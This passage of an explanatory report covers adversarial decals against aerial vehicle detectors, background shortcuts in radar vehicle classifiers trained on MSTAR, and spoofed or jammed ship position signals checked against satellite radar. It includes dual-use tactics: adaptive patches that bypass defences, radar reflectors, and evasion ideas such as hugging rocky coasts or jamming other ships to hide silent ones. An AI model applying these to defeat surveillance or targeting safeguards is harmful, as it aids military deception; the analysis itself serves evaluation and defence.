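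Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals on 11 models. DeepLabv3, a segmentation model the attackers had no access to, was the most affected. It lost 60 percentage points more vehicles to the computed decal than to the ordinary marking, but it had found only 27% of the vehicles even when they carried no decal. SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the same family as one the attackers had, lost less than two extra points. In a separate test with two models that share part of their design, a decal gained 15 points against the model it was computed for and only three against the other.

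The three detectors that the attackers had not seen resisted the decal about as well as RetinaNet, which the attackers had seen. This is weak evidence about whether the attack transfers, since the decal barely worked on RetinaNet. The ordinary marking accounts for between a third and nine-tenths of the vehicles that the four detectors stopped detecting. A study without such a comparison could wrongly attribute most of that effect to the adversarial pattern.

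### Defences and attackers who know them

Developers can train a detector on attacked images. They compute patches designed to fool their own detector, add the patched images to the training set with the correct labels, and repeat this as the detector improves. *PBCAT* (2025) applies this approach to patches that an attacker could physically make. The detector may learn to resist only the kinds of patch its developers thought of.

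Another defence finds the patch and masks it before the image reaches the detector. This works only if enough of the target remains visible. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that accuracy in locating patches was a poor guide to how well a defence protected the detector, and that average precision on the attacked object was a better one. Shrestha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that printable patches may also be harder to locate because they contain less of the fine detail that some defences use to find patches.

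Some defences provably limit how much a patch can affect a model's answer. One version cuts a picture into many small pieces, has a model name the object in each piece, and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most 20 of 100 pieces, it can change at most 20 votes. Moving a vote from "truck" to another answer reduces the lead of "truck" by two, so the patch can reduce it by at most 40. If "truck" leads by more than 40, no patch of that size can change the result, whatever its pattern and however much the attacker knows. But the guarantee doesn't cover larger patches, and a car that fills 90 pixels can't be cut into many useful pieces.

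The other defences have no such guarantee, and an attacker who knows about them can include them in the computation. In the formula, s is then the score after the defence is applied. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack, using 11 detectors and 94,000 images, and found that attackers who adapted in this way could substantially bypass them. Defences that used complex or partly random models held up relatively well, as did those that relied on properties common to all patches. The tests covered object detection in general, so they don't show how the defences would perform on aerial images.

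If shrinking a patch by a tenth can remove its effect, running the detector on several resized copies of each picture might be a simpler way to find the hidden target. The attacker could compute a patch that works at more sizes, but it would probably be weaker at each of them. Resizing would also add computing time and some false alarms. Woo and Lee propose checking consecutive video frames for a vehicle that keeps disappearing. These studies did not test either idea.

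### Laboratory curiosity or unused weapon

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch is worth taking seriously only if it works at least as well as simple camouflage. A net can hide a truck from people and from detectors the army knows nothing about, whereas a patch is aimed at one detector, may stop working after that detector is updated, and can make the truck more conspicuous to anyone watching the video. On this view, an army has little reason to print a patch, and the researchers conclude that patches are not an immediate threat to overhead detection.

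Du and colleagues consider the threat realistic because an attacker can get full access to the detector if it is open-source, or if the attacker obtains a copy and reverse-engineers it. A captured drone could provide that copy. A patch also doesn't have to work often to be worth using. If a truck is worth $100,000 and a patch reduces the chance of losing it by two percentage points, the patch saves an average of $2,000 per drone attack, far more than a printed sheet costs.

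However, the calculation leaves out alternatives such as nets. If a net reduces the chance of loss by 20 points, the truck's crew should use the net. Hartnett and colleagues rest much of their case on the comparison between patches and nets, but none of these studies tested it. An army could also combine the two by printing a computed pattern on a net.

Like the Russian stripes, a bright printed sheet makes sense mainly when software does the searching. But drones often search from high up, where the pattern blurs. By the time a drone is close enough for the pattern to work, its operator may already have picked the truck.

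Cars and trucks seen from orbit cover so few pixels that the sceptics have much the stronger case. For low-flying drones whose detector is known to the attacker, street-level results are strong enough that a defender shouldn't dismiss the threat. A test could settle the matter by filming the same truck bare, under a net, with a plain sheet and with a sheet bearing a computed pattern, from several heights, and running the footage through detectors the attacker had never seen. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about 100 pairs of pictures would be enough to tell a 12% success rate from zero. That is a modest number for an army or for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose SABER programme is meant to attack military AI in realistic conditions.

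## Radar target recognition trained on the MSTAR collection

Colour has almost no effect on a radar echo, so paint or a printed patch that might confuse a drone's camera offers little protection against synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Radar classifiers name the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time on MSTAR, the standard public collection of radar images of military vehicles. But when Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image, a classifier trained on the surrounding ground still gave the right name 73% of the time. The 99% figure is therefore poor evidence of how well a classifier would recognise a vehicle in a different location.

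### How radar forms an image

A SAR sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records their echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The radar's own movement gives the position along the flight path, because objects ahead of the radar return a slightly higher frequency than objects behind it. Software combines hundreds or thousands of pulses into one image, and two formulas give its sharpness:

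range resolution = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

cross-range resolution = wavelength ÷ (2 × angle swept)

Bandwidth is the range of frequencies in each pulse. The angle swept, in radians, is how far the radar's line of sight to the target turns while it collects echoes. A bandwidth of 1,200 megahertz lets the radar separate points 12.5 centimetres apart. At a wavelength of three centimetres, the radar must sweep about three degrees to separate points 30 centimetres apart.

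Smooth metal acts like a mirror at these wavelengths and reflects most pulses away from the radar. A tank therefore appears as a handful of bright points with a dark shadow behind them. The points come from surfaces that face the radar and from corners that bounce the pulse straight back. A flat panel one metre long returns a strong echo only within about one degree of facing the radar. If the vehicle turns three degrees, one bright point can vanish and another can appear elsewhere.

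Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that the image also changes when a crew turns the turret, opens a door or removes a fuel tank. The ground affects the image too, because some pulses bounce between the vehicle and the soil before they return. In the paper's tests, classifiers trained without variation in ground roughness lost more than four percentage points of accuracy.

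### Ten vehicles in a field

DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory released MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) in the late 1990s. The standard test uses ten vehicles: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four lighter armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2), a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. An aircraft recorded them from almost every compass direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that the collection includes three grassland sites, but that most of the public images come from one. They estimate that more than half of all radar target recognition studies still rely on MSTAR.

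Researchers normally train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Those two degrees make little difference. A vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow 8.2 metres long at 17 degrees and 9.3 metres long at 15 degrees, compared with 2.5 metres at 45 degrees.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, note that the training and test sets also contain exactly the same vehicles, with the same equipment, in the same places. A classifier that memorised how one T-72 looked on one patch of grass would therefore do very well on the test set.

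### Naming the vehicle from the grass

Specialists have known about this weakness since at least 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach warned in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* against overestimating scores of 97 to 100% on MSTAR. Later researchers measured how much the ground contributes to such scores, and Shaya's paper collects several of their results. One group trained a network on the ground alone and got more than 40% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Another group trained a network on whole images, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the ground from the test images, almost as low as the 27% it scored when they hid the vehicle instead.

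Removing the ground only at test time exaggerates the effect, because the network was never trained on vehicles surrounded by black. Shaya avoided this problem by masking the training and test images in the same way. The images were 128 pixels square, and Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames averaged 73.3% accuracy over three training runs. With a smaller hole of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was 74.9%. Since the size of the hole made so little difference, the clues must lie throughout the ground and not just in leftover bits of vehicle or shadow.

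In the opposite test, with only the vehicle visible, the network scored 98.5%. The vehicle alone is therefore enough for a high score, but training on whole images doesn't restrict a network to using it. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues estimated how much the vehicle, shadow and ground each influenced eight such networks. They replaced these regions with noise in every combination and averaged how much each region added to the score for the right answer. The ground accounted for 27 to 50% of the total influence. In the most accurate of the eight networks, it had almost twice the influence of the vehicle.

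Grass can identify a vehicle because each one stood on its own patch, and the patches differed. The height, density and moisture of grass all affect its echo. Li and colleagues compared the classes by their signal-to-clutter ratio, in decibels:

signal-to-clutter ratio = 20 × log₁₀(average brightness of vehicle ÷ average brightness of ground)

If a tank is four times as bright as the grass around it and a truck is five times as bright as a drier patch, their target-to-background brightness ratios are 12 and 14 decibels, and a classifier could tell them apart without using their shapes. In MSTAR, each class has about the same ratio in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomized the ratio by adjusting the ground, the networks relied on the ground less, but the larger ones still used its texture. The ratio explains much of the link between class and ground, although Shaya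 notes that the collection details that might explain it fully are not public.

### A newer collection with the same shortcut

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They placed 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil) and imaged them from a drone at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Their count of 194,324 images includes two versions of nearly every image, in different coordinates. Shaya counts 97,375 in a single version, which is almost seven times the size of MSTAR.

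The best of ten methods scored 96.4% when Liu and colleagues divided the images at random between training and testing. That split probably inflated the scores, because the radar recorded each view in four polarisations (orientations of the radar waves), so a random split can put near-copies of a training image in the test set. In a harder test, they trained the methods on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from the city, factory and woodland, and the best method scored 33.6%.

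Shaya repeated the masking experiment on both splits:

| Visible part of the image | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The ground had helped the network recognize vehicles in the familiar scenes but led it to misidentify them in the new ones. Masking the ground recovered only eight points there, so most of the drop has other causes. Buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes, and masking the surroundings doesn't correct either problem.

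Training on more radar images did not remove the shortcut. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on complete MSTAR images but scored six points higher on the ground alone, at 79.2%.

These results don't translate directly into a military failure rate. Telling apart 40 civilian vehicle models, some of them similar cars, is harder than telling a tank from a truck. But the test gives the classifier a small image that already contains a vehicle, while a real triage system must first find the vehicle.

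### Unfamiliar angles and missing vehicles

Changes in viewing angle reduce accuracy about as much as changes of scene. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR with 230 images per vehicle and varied the radar's depression angle (its angle below horizontal). Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when the gap was 30 degrees and 26% when it was 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, and training at both 30 and 60 degrees gave 71.3%.

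Compass direction matters at least as much. When Liu and colleagues trained methods on images from one-sixth of the compass circle and tested them on the rest, the best method identified 29% of targets correctly. Changing the radar's frequency band or polarisation reduced accuracy much less, and the best methods still scored around 85 to 89%.

A military's image library is likely to have many images of old vehicles and few of new ones. Shaya simulated this imbalance by training a network on all 40 vehicles at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the network identified the other ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at that angle. It labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 vehicles it had seen at 60 degrees, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep view with those vehicles.

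This error is dangerous for an analyst searching for a new launcher, because the system may report the launcher as an ordinary truck. Shaya calls such errors "confident", but the published results include only label counts, not confidence scores.

Shaya suggests comparing each image's angle with the nearest angle in the library for every vehicle it might show, and sending the image to an analyst if any gap is large. This needs no new model, since the radar records its own angle. But if ten vehicles are missing at 60 degrees, the rule would send every image taken at 60 degrees to an analyst, because each might show one of those vehicles. If the rule checked only the vehicle the network had named, it would miss most of the cases where the network mistakes a missing vehicle for another.

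### Training on simulated radar

Simulation could fill the gaps, because software can calculate a radar image of a 3D model from any angle. The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE collection in 2019 to test this idea. It pairs 1,345 real radar images of ten vehicles with simulated versions of the same views. Classifiers trained only on the simulated images have correctly identified the vehicle in about 95% of the real ones.

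Camus and colleagues argued in 2022 that SAMPLE makes the task unrealistically easy. The dataset's makers modelled the actual vehicles, using notes and photographs from the original collection, and shifted the real images to line up with the simulated ones. They also included only views from 10 to 80 degrees around the vehicle. The simulated ground is less realistic, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes it as a uniform random rough surface whose echoes differ noticeably from those of real ground.

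Camus and colleagues made their own simulated images from 3D models they found online. Their bulldozer had its blade raised, while the real one had lowered it to the ground, and some of their turrets pointed the wrong way. An army would probably make similar mistakes when modelling an opponent's vehicle. They then tried the training methods that had done well on SAMPLE and tested the results on real MSTAR images from all directions:

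| Training method | SAMPLE | Looser simulation | Looser simulation, randomly shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64% | 24% | 43% |
| Smoothed labels, added noise and dropout | 91% | 20% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 27% | 54% |

The combination in the second row is meant to stop a network from memorising its training images. It was the best method on SAMPLE but among the worst with the looser simulation. Adversarial training, which alters each training image in the direction that most increases the network's error, held up better. Moving the simulated vehicles a few pixels off centre roughly doubled its accuracy. Much of the earlier success had therefore depended on careful alignment.

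Camus and colleagues reached 75% accuracy by also varying the noise, sharpness and ground in the simulated images. In 2026 the same three researchers and three others reached 87% with a faster simulator and 30 ground surfaces. Their classifier could not have memorised MSTAR's patches of grass, because its training data contained no real images. The 87% is therefore better evidence of vehicle recognition than the usual 99%, though years of work against the same test set may have tuned the method to it.

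The simulator could also shorten retraining. It produced 648,000 images in under four hours on one graphics card, while the 2022 simulation took two weeks on two personal computers. An army that obtained a reasonable 3D model of a new vehicle could have training images the same day.

### Reflectors, interference and false echoes

An opponent can reduce a classifier's accuracy without special equipment by parking on different ground or turning a turret. Tools that directly change the radar image offer more control, but the evidence for them varies widely.

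Armies have used simple metal reflectors against radar in war. A reflector made of three plates at right angles sends a pulse back towards the radar from a wide range of directions, so even a small one can look as bright as a much larger object. Several together can imitate a vehicle or hide a real one in their glare. In August 2022 the British defence ministry said that Russian forces had almost certainly put pyramid-shaped reflectors in the river beside two damaged bridges near Kherson, probably to hide the bridges from SAR and missile seekers. This is good evidence that armies consider reflectors worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the reflectors fooled a classifier. Reflectors would probably be worse at imitating a particular type of vehicle, because the vehicle's pattern of bright points changes with every few degrees of viewing angle and the reflectors' pattern would have to change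 in the same way.

Ground transmitters can interfere with a radar satellite because the echoes it detects are very faint. The satellite's pulse weakens on the way down and again on the way back, while a signal from the ground travels only one way. Military radars that share a frequency band with Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites already leave bright streaks across the satellites' images. An air-defence radar can cause these streaks in normal operation, so they don't prove deliberate jamming. Unlike a hidden tank, the streaks are obvious to anyone who opens the image, and the analyst can request an image from a satellite that uses another band. A more advanced transmitter could record the radar's pulse and return altered copies to make false objects appear in the image. Researchers have studied this in simulation, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of its use against a satellite in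 war.

Attacks on the classifier itself are still confined to the laboratory. Researchers have computed where to add a few false bright points, and how bright to make them, so that a network misidentifies the vehicle. They normally add the points to stored images. Doing the same in the field would require placing reflectors precisely and keeping them effective as the radar moved.

The attacker may also have no real radar images of the target. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) examines this case using the SAMPLE collection, with attack settings chosen without any real images. At least three of the networks in the study identified the real images with 100% accuracy before any attack. A successful attack on a collection so easy to classify would not show that the method works in the field.

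### What 90% accuracy leaves out

In September 2025 the Finnish satellite company ICEYE and the Polish firm SATIM launched a product that finds ships, aircraft and vehicles in ICEYE's radar images. They claimed "over 90% accuracy", according to Aviation Defence Universe's *ICEYE and SATIM announce launch of Detect & Classify product* (2025). The product is now called Object Detection & Identification. On its *Intelligence software* page, ICEYE repeats the figure and promises that customers will "know what's on the ground and at sea with certainty".

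The page does not define accuracy, which could mean recall, precision or correct naming. If it means recall, the software could still raise many false alarms. Suppose an image covers 100 square kilometres and contains 50 vehicles, and the software finds 45 of them, a recall of 90%. With one false alarm per ten square kilometres, 82% of its flags are correct. With ten false alarms per square kilometre, the rate once reported for Maven in Ukraine, only 4% are correct.

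Another satellite company publishes slightly more. Planet's *Technical Specification* gives its ship detector an F1 score of 0.86, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score doesn't tell a buyer how many targets a system misses or how many of its detections are wrong, because 98% precision with 77% recall gives about the same score as 86% for both. A buyer should ask for precision and recall separately, and for the number of false alarms per square kilometre of empty land.

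The classes matter just as much, because separating ships, aircraft and vehicles is far easier than separating types of tank. ICEYE's page gives a single figure for all classes. Oxford (2025) reports in *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection* that SATIM's chief executive cites the company's large catalogue of objects. Shaya's results suggest asking which objects are missing from the catalogue and how the software labels them.

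ICEYE's page also does not list the test sites. If the same air bases appeared in training and testing, the software might have learned which aircraft usually stand on which apron. Performance may also depend on viewing angle. ICEYE's *Detect & Classify* documentation includes a sample order for a view 20 to 35 degrees from the vertical, or 55 to 70 degrees below the horizontal. In Shaya's tests, training at other angles transferred worst to 60 degrees.

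Neither ICEYE page mentions tests with decoys, reflectors or interference. The company may share such results privately, as it does the detailed format of its detection files. Without those results, a buyer can't tell how the software would perform against an opponent trying to deceive it.

The answer is especially important because the product's users are "no longer just SAR experts", according to Intelligence Community News' *SATIM and ICEYE launch Detect & Classify*, which also mentions tactical teams locating assets for targeting. Most people can check the label on a truck in an ordinary photograph, but in a radar image the truck is a few bright points, and a user without training may have little choice but to accept the label.

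## Finding ships that falsify or switch off their position signals

Radar labels are often easier to check at sea than on land, because most large ships broadcast their identity and position over AIS. Software can compare these broadcasts with a satellite radar image and flag every mismatch, which should expose ships that have gone silent or are reporting a false position. But many mismatches have innocent causes, and jamming satellite navigation creates more of them.

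### Silent ships and invented voyages

An Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter takes the ship's position from its satellite navigation receiver and broadcasts it at intervals of two seconds to three minutes. Nearby ships use the messages to avoid collisions, and shore stations and satellites record them. The system has no built-in way to check that a message is true.

A ship with no recorded AIS signal is often breaking no rule. Fishing vessels are exempt from the international regulations that require AIS, according to Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*. Signals from a working transmitter can also go unrecorded because the transmitter is weak or satellite reception is poor. In the Persian Gulf, captains have switched off their transmitters to avoid becoming targets, according to Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic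 as Hormuz Tensions Escalate*.

Some crews falsify their ship's position. In February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks ships by satellite.

Outsiders can also fake a ship's AIS track without the ship's involvement. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes AIS data that showed nine Swedish Navy vessels on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, positions the navy confirmed were false. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked on the case, noticed an unusual pattern in the messages and searched for it elsewhere. He found it in the tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels and confirmed false positions for 15 of them, from seven countries, according to The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship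 Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) puts the total at more than 100 warships since August 2020. The larger figures rest mainly on the shared pattern, so the count of 15 is more reliable.

Many of the fake tracks led into the waters off Russian-occupied Crimea. Bergman said in a radio interview carried by KENW (2021) that someone had gone to some effort to make them plausible. Engadget reports that the tracks were identifiable as fake because the false messages all came from receivers on shore, while satellites showed the ships' real positions. Analysts suspected a single culprit, possibly Russia, but had no proof.

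### Honest ships in the wrong place

Signals from navigation satellites are very faint when they reach a ship, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signal and leaves the receiver without a reliable position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit that makes the receiver calculate a false position. The ship's AIS transmitter then broadcasts that position, even though nobody on board has done anything wrong.

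Armed forces interfere with satellite navigation mainly to throw off drones and missiles, but the interference also affects commercial ships. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports a count by the shipping intelligence firm Windward, which found that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Persian Gulf on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 incidents on 655 vessels by 3 March, typically lasting three to four hours each. A third firm, Starboard Maritime Intelligence, counted at least 1,000 affected ships, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. The firms were probably not counting quite the same thing, but each found that interference had affected hundreds of ships or more.

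Software can reject some false positions because they are plainly impossible. In May about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots but making no progress. A harder case arose on 10 March, when ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking service MarineTraffic recognised these voyages as false partly because they did not match the ships' reported headings. A spoofer who also produced consistent headings would be harder to catch.

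The interference lasted well beyond the spring. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming near Hormuz was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November. Tracking data can also miss many ships. Independent trackers saw only single-digit numbers of ships passing through the strait, while US Navy data showed about 30 a day, according to a 24 September advisory from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026). JMIC does not explain the gap, but ships crossing with their transmitters off would produce one.

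The problem is older in the Baltic, though fewer cases have been counted there. A monitoring station on the Danish island of Bornholm recorded 11 cases of interference in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 30 in 2026 by the time Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) appeared. Estonia has recorded at least 60 incidents on ships since the start of 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi*, which cites an investigation by The Times. These figures almost certainly understate the problem. Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS?* reports that the Finnish coast guard keeps no statistics, but calls interference practically constant in the eastern Gulf of Finland and thinks it probably contributed to several near misses.

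GPS interference around Stockholm rose sharply again from 21 to 23 November 2026. The Swedish Transport Agency saw no sign of a natural cause but would not blame a state without evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports that one analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. If that is right, radar could have detected the ship as an echo without an AIS report. But its jamming could also have made nearby ships with their trackers on appear as echoes without AIS reports.

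### Matching echoes to reports

Matching radar images with AIS reports is difficult because a ship's nearest AIS report may be minutes or hours older or newer than the image, and the ship moves in between. Kroodsma and colleagues used a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, to estimate how far and in what direction ships were likely to move. To find where a tug doing 10 knots is likely to be ten minutes later, for example, they looked up every tug that had been doing 10 knots and mapped where each one went. They made 1,296 such maps for different kinds of ship, speeds and time gaps.

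The software pairs the most probable echo and ship first, removes both from the list, and repeats. It should accept a pair only if the ship is a better explanation for the echo than a silent ship or a false detection would be:

p × r > d × r + f

Here p is the probability, per square kilometre, that the reporting ship was where the echo appeared, and r is the chance that the radar detects such a ship. d is the density of silent ships, and f is the density of false echoes.

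In the studied part of the Indian Ocean, the right-hand side came to about 0.000025 per square kilometre. Suppose r is close to 1. A ship that could be anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres has a p of 0.001, so the software should accept the match. If the ship could be anywhere in 100,000 square kilometres, p is 0.00001 and the software should reject the match. In crowded waters, the ship's position must be known much more precisely. With one unexplained echo per 100 square kilometres, the ship's possible area must be smaller than 100 square kilometres for the software to accept the match.

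Kroodsma and colleagues applied the method to 24 radar images of two tuna-fishing areas, one in the Indian Ocean and one in the Pacific. Every ship fell into one of four groups:

| Radar | AIS | Ships | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 391 | a ship reporting its true position |
| Yes | No | 102 | a silent ship, a lost or false report, or a false echo |
| No | Yes | 138 | a ship the radar missed, or a false report |
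| No | No | about 89 | a silent ship the radar missed |

The last number, about 89, is an estimate of the silent ships that radar missed. Radar detected about 20% of 20-metre vessels and over 90% of 60-metre ones, so a few small silent ships in the images imply many more that went undetected. The researchers used these detection rates to estimate the total number of silent ships, then subtracted the 102 that radar found.

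The third row is the one relevant to spoofing. It contains about a quarter of the ships using AIS, nearly all of them small vessels that the radar had probably simply missed. The count would have been far higher if the researchers had not first removed the AIS beacons that crews attach to fishing lines. There were 911 beacons, compared with 203 ships, and a beacon's reflector is too small to show up in the images.

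### What a missing echo is worth

Suppose 1,000 honest ships are broadcasting AIS positions in an area and someone adds 20 invented tracks. A radar detector with 95% recall misses 50 of the honest ships, and the invented ships produce no echo. That leaves 70 AIS tracks without a radar match, 50 of which belong to honest ships. An analyst who reads each "AIS only" flag as a sign of spoofing would therefore be wrong 71% of the time.

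For H honest ships, F invented tracks and a recall of r:

share of "AIS only" tracks that are invented = F ÷ (F + H × (1 − r))

The result depends heavily on recall. It also gets worse when jamming moves honest ships to false positions. The last row below assumes that 100 of the 1,000 ships appear somewhere else in the search area, in empty water:

| Case | "AIS only" tracks | Invented | Share invented |
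|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall | 70 | 20 | 29% |
| 74% recall, as in the tuna-fishing areas | 280 | 20 | 7% |
| 95% recall, 100 honest ships displaced | 165 | 20 | 12% |

Each displaced ship can cause two flags, one at its reported position and one at its true position. In the last case, the radar finds 95 of the 100 displaced ships at their true positions, where no AIS report explains them. If it also finds 30 ships that have switched off their transmitters, the analyst gets 125 "radar only" flags, about three-quarters of them for ships that are still transmitting. An opponent could therefore make a few silent ships harder to pick out by jamming the others.

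Radar misses aren't random. A small wooden boat that leaves no echo on Monday probably leaves none on Thursday either, so a second image helps less than it would if misses were random. In that case, the radar would miss only two or three of the 1,000 honest ships twice, and nearly 90% of the tracks still unmatched would be invented.

The weight given to a missing radar echo should depend on how likely the radar was to detect that particular ship. If it detects 95% of vessels of the claimed size, a missing echo raises the odds that the track is invented by a factor of 20. For a 20-metre boat that the radar detects 20% of the time, the factor is only 1.25. Fake warships should therefore be much easier to expose than fake trawlers, though some warships have hulls designed to weaken their echo.

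A satellite also has to pass over while the false track is being broadcast. One of Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites covers most coastal waters every 12 days, and a pair covers them every six. A pair therefore has roughly a one in three chance of imaging the area during a false track that lasts two days, as those of the Swedish ships did. Armed forces with more satellites can improve those odds, but they still need to image the right area of sea.

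### The xView3 challenge

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch ran an international competition in 2021 to improve ship detection in radar images. The dataset, described in *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin et al., 2022), contains 991 Sentinel-1 images with 243,018 labelled ships and structures. The objects are tiny, and the boxes around them cover only 0.005% of the pixels.

To label the images, an algorithm first marked points that were unusually bright compared with the sea around them, and a neural network removed noise and estimated each object's length. Matching with AIS then supplied identities. Ship registries and a model of movement patterns showed which vessels were fishing boats, which people often can't tell from a radar image. Professional labellers separately marked by eye the 437 images used for validation and scoring, but the 554 training images had only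 the automatic labels.

The organisers multiplied the score for finding objects by an average of the others, so that a model which found few objects could not do well overall:

total = detection × (1 + near shore + vessel + fishing + length) ÷ 5

The first four scores are F1 scores, and the fifth measures errors in estimated length. More than 2,000 people took part. These are the winner's results on images that the organisers had held back, next to those of the simple model they supplied as a starting point:

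| Task | Winner | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Finding objects within 2 km of shore | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Telling vessels from fixed structures | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Telling fishing vessels from others | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The winner classified the objects it found well but was much worse at finding them. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed 23% of objects overall and 47% of those near the shore. Some of those errors may come from incorrect labels, since only a fifth of the vessel labels in the whole collection were high-confidence.

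Paolo and colleagues attribute the trouble near the shore to rocks, reflections and other clutter. The training labels may have made it worse. The automatic method was also weak near the coast, so some ships there presumably had no label, and training would have penalised a model for finding them. Staying close to a rocky coast therefore looks like a sensible way for a captain to avoid this kind of search.

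The competition tested radar detection and did not ask anyone to expose a false AIS track.

### The fishing fleet that AIS does not show

Global Fishing Watch later applied similar methods to much of the world's coastal waters. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared ships found in radar images from 2017 to 2021, covering more than 15% of the ocean, with 53 billion AIS positions. They concluded that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels, and 21 to 30% of other vessels such as cargo ships and tankers, did not appear in public tracking data.

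The radar detection is fairly reliable. The method found more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but did worse when ships were less than a kilometre apart, as they might be in a crowded anchorage. After a good deal of filtering, false echoes probably made up no more than 2% of detections. A car on a coastal motorway, for example, can appear to be in the water because its movement shifts its position in a radar image by more than a kilometre.

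The classification of vessels as fishing or non-fishing is less certain. The network used each ship's estimated length and 11 maps of its surroundings, including depth, distance from port and water temperature, rather than the ship's appearance. It was right about 90% of the time on vessels with AIS, but the finding is about vessels without AIS, and nobody has a list of those to check against. The researchers expect more errors in places such as Southeast Asia, where AIS shows very little of the activity.

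Vessels may also be "not publicly tracked" without hiding, because many are not required to carry AIS and others may broadcast where satellites receive the signal poorly. About 30,000 untracked vessels were at sea in the study area at any moment, far too many to investigate one by one. A radar echo without an AIS report is a much better reason to send an aircraft in northern European waters, where most ships report, than off Bangladesh, where hardly any vessels appear in the tracking data.

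### False reports as training labels

Analysts in these projects use AIS to check the detector's output, and it also supplies many of the models' training labels, so a false AIS report can become a false label.

Both projects start with the radar echo, so an invented track across empty water produces no label. But if the track passes close to a ship that isn't broadcasting its position, the software may give that ship the invented identity, and a trawler could enter the training data as a naval vessel. The 2024 method compares the length in the AIS record with the length estimated from the radar image, so it should reject a 150-metre warship matched to a 40-metre trawler. The matching rule that Kroodsma and colleagues published in 2022 has no length check, and neither method would detect a false identity of about the right length.

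Jamming, by contrast, can shift an honest ship's reported position, so that its radar echo no longer matches a position signal and can't be labelled with the ship's identity in the training data. This is fairly harmless if developers treat the unmatched echo as unknown, but if they treat it as noise, they train the detector to ignore real ships.

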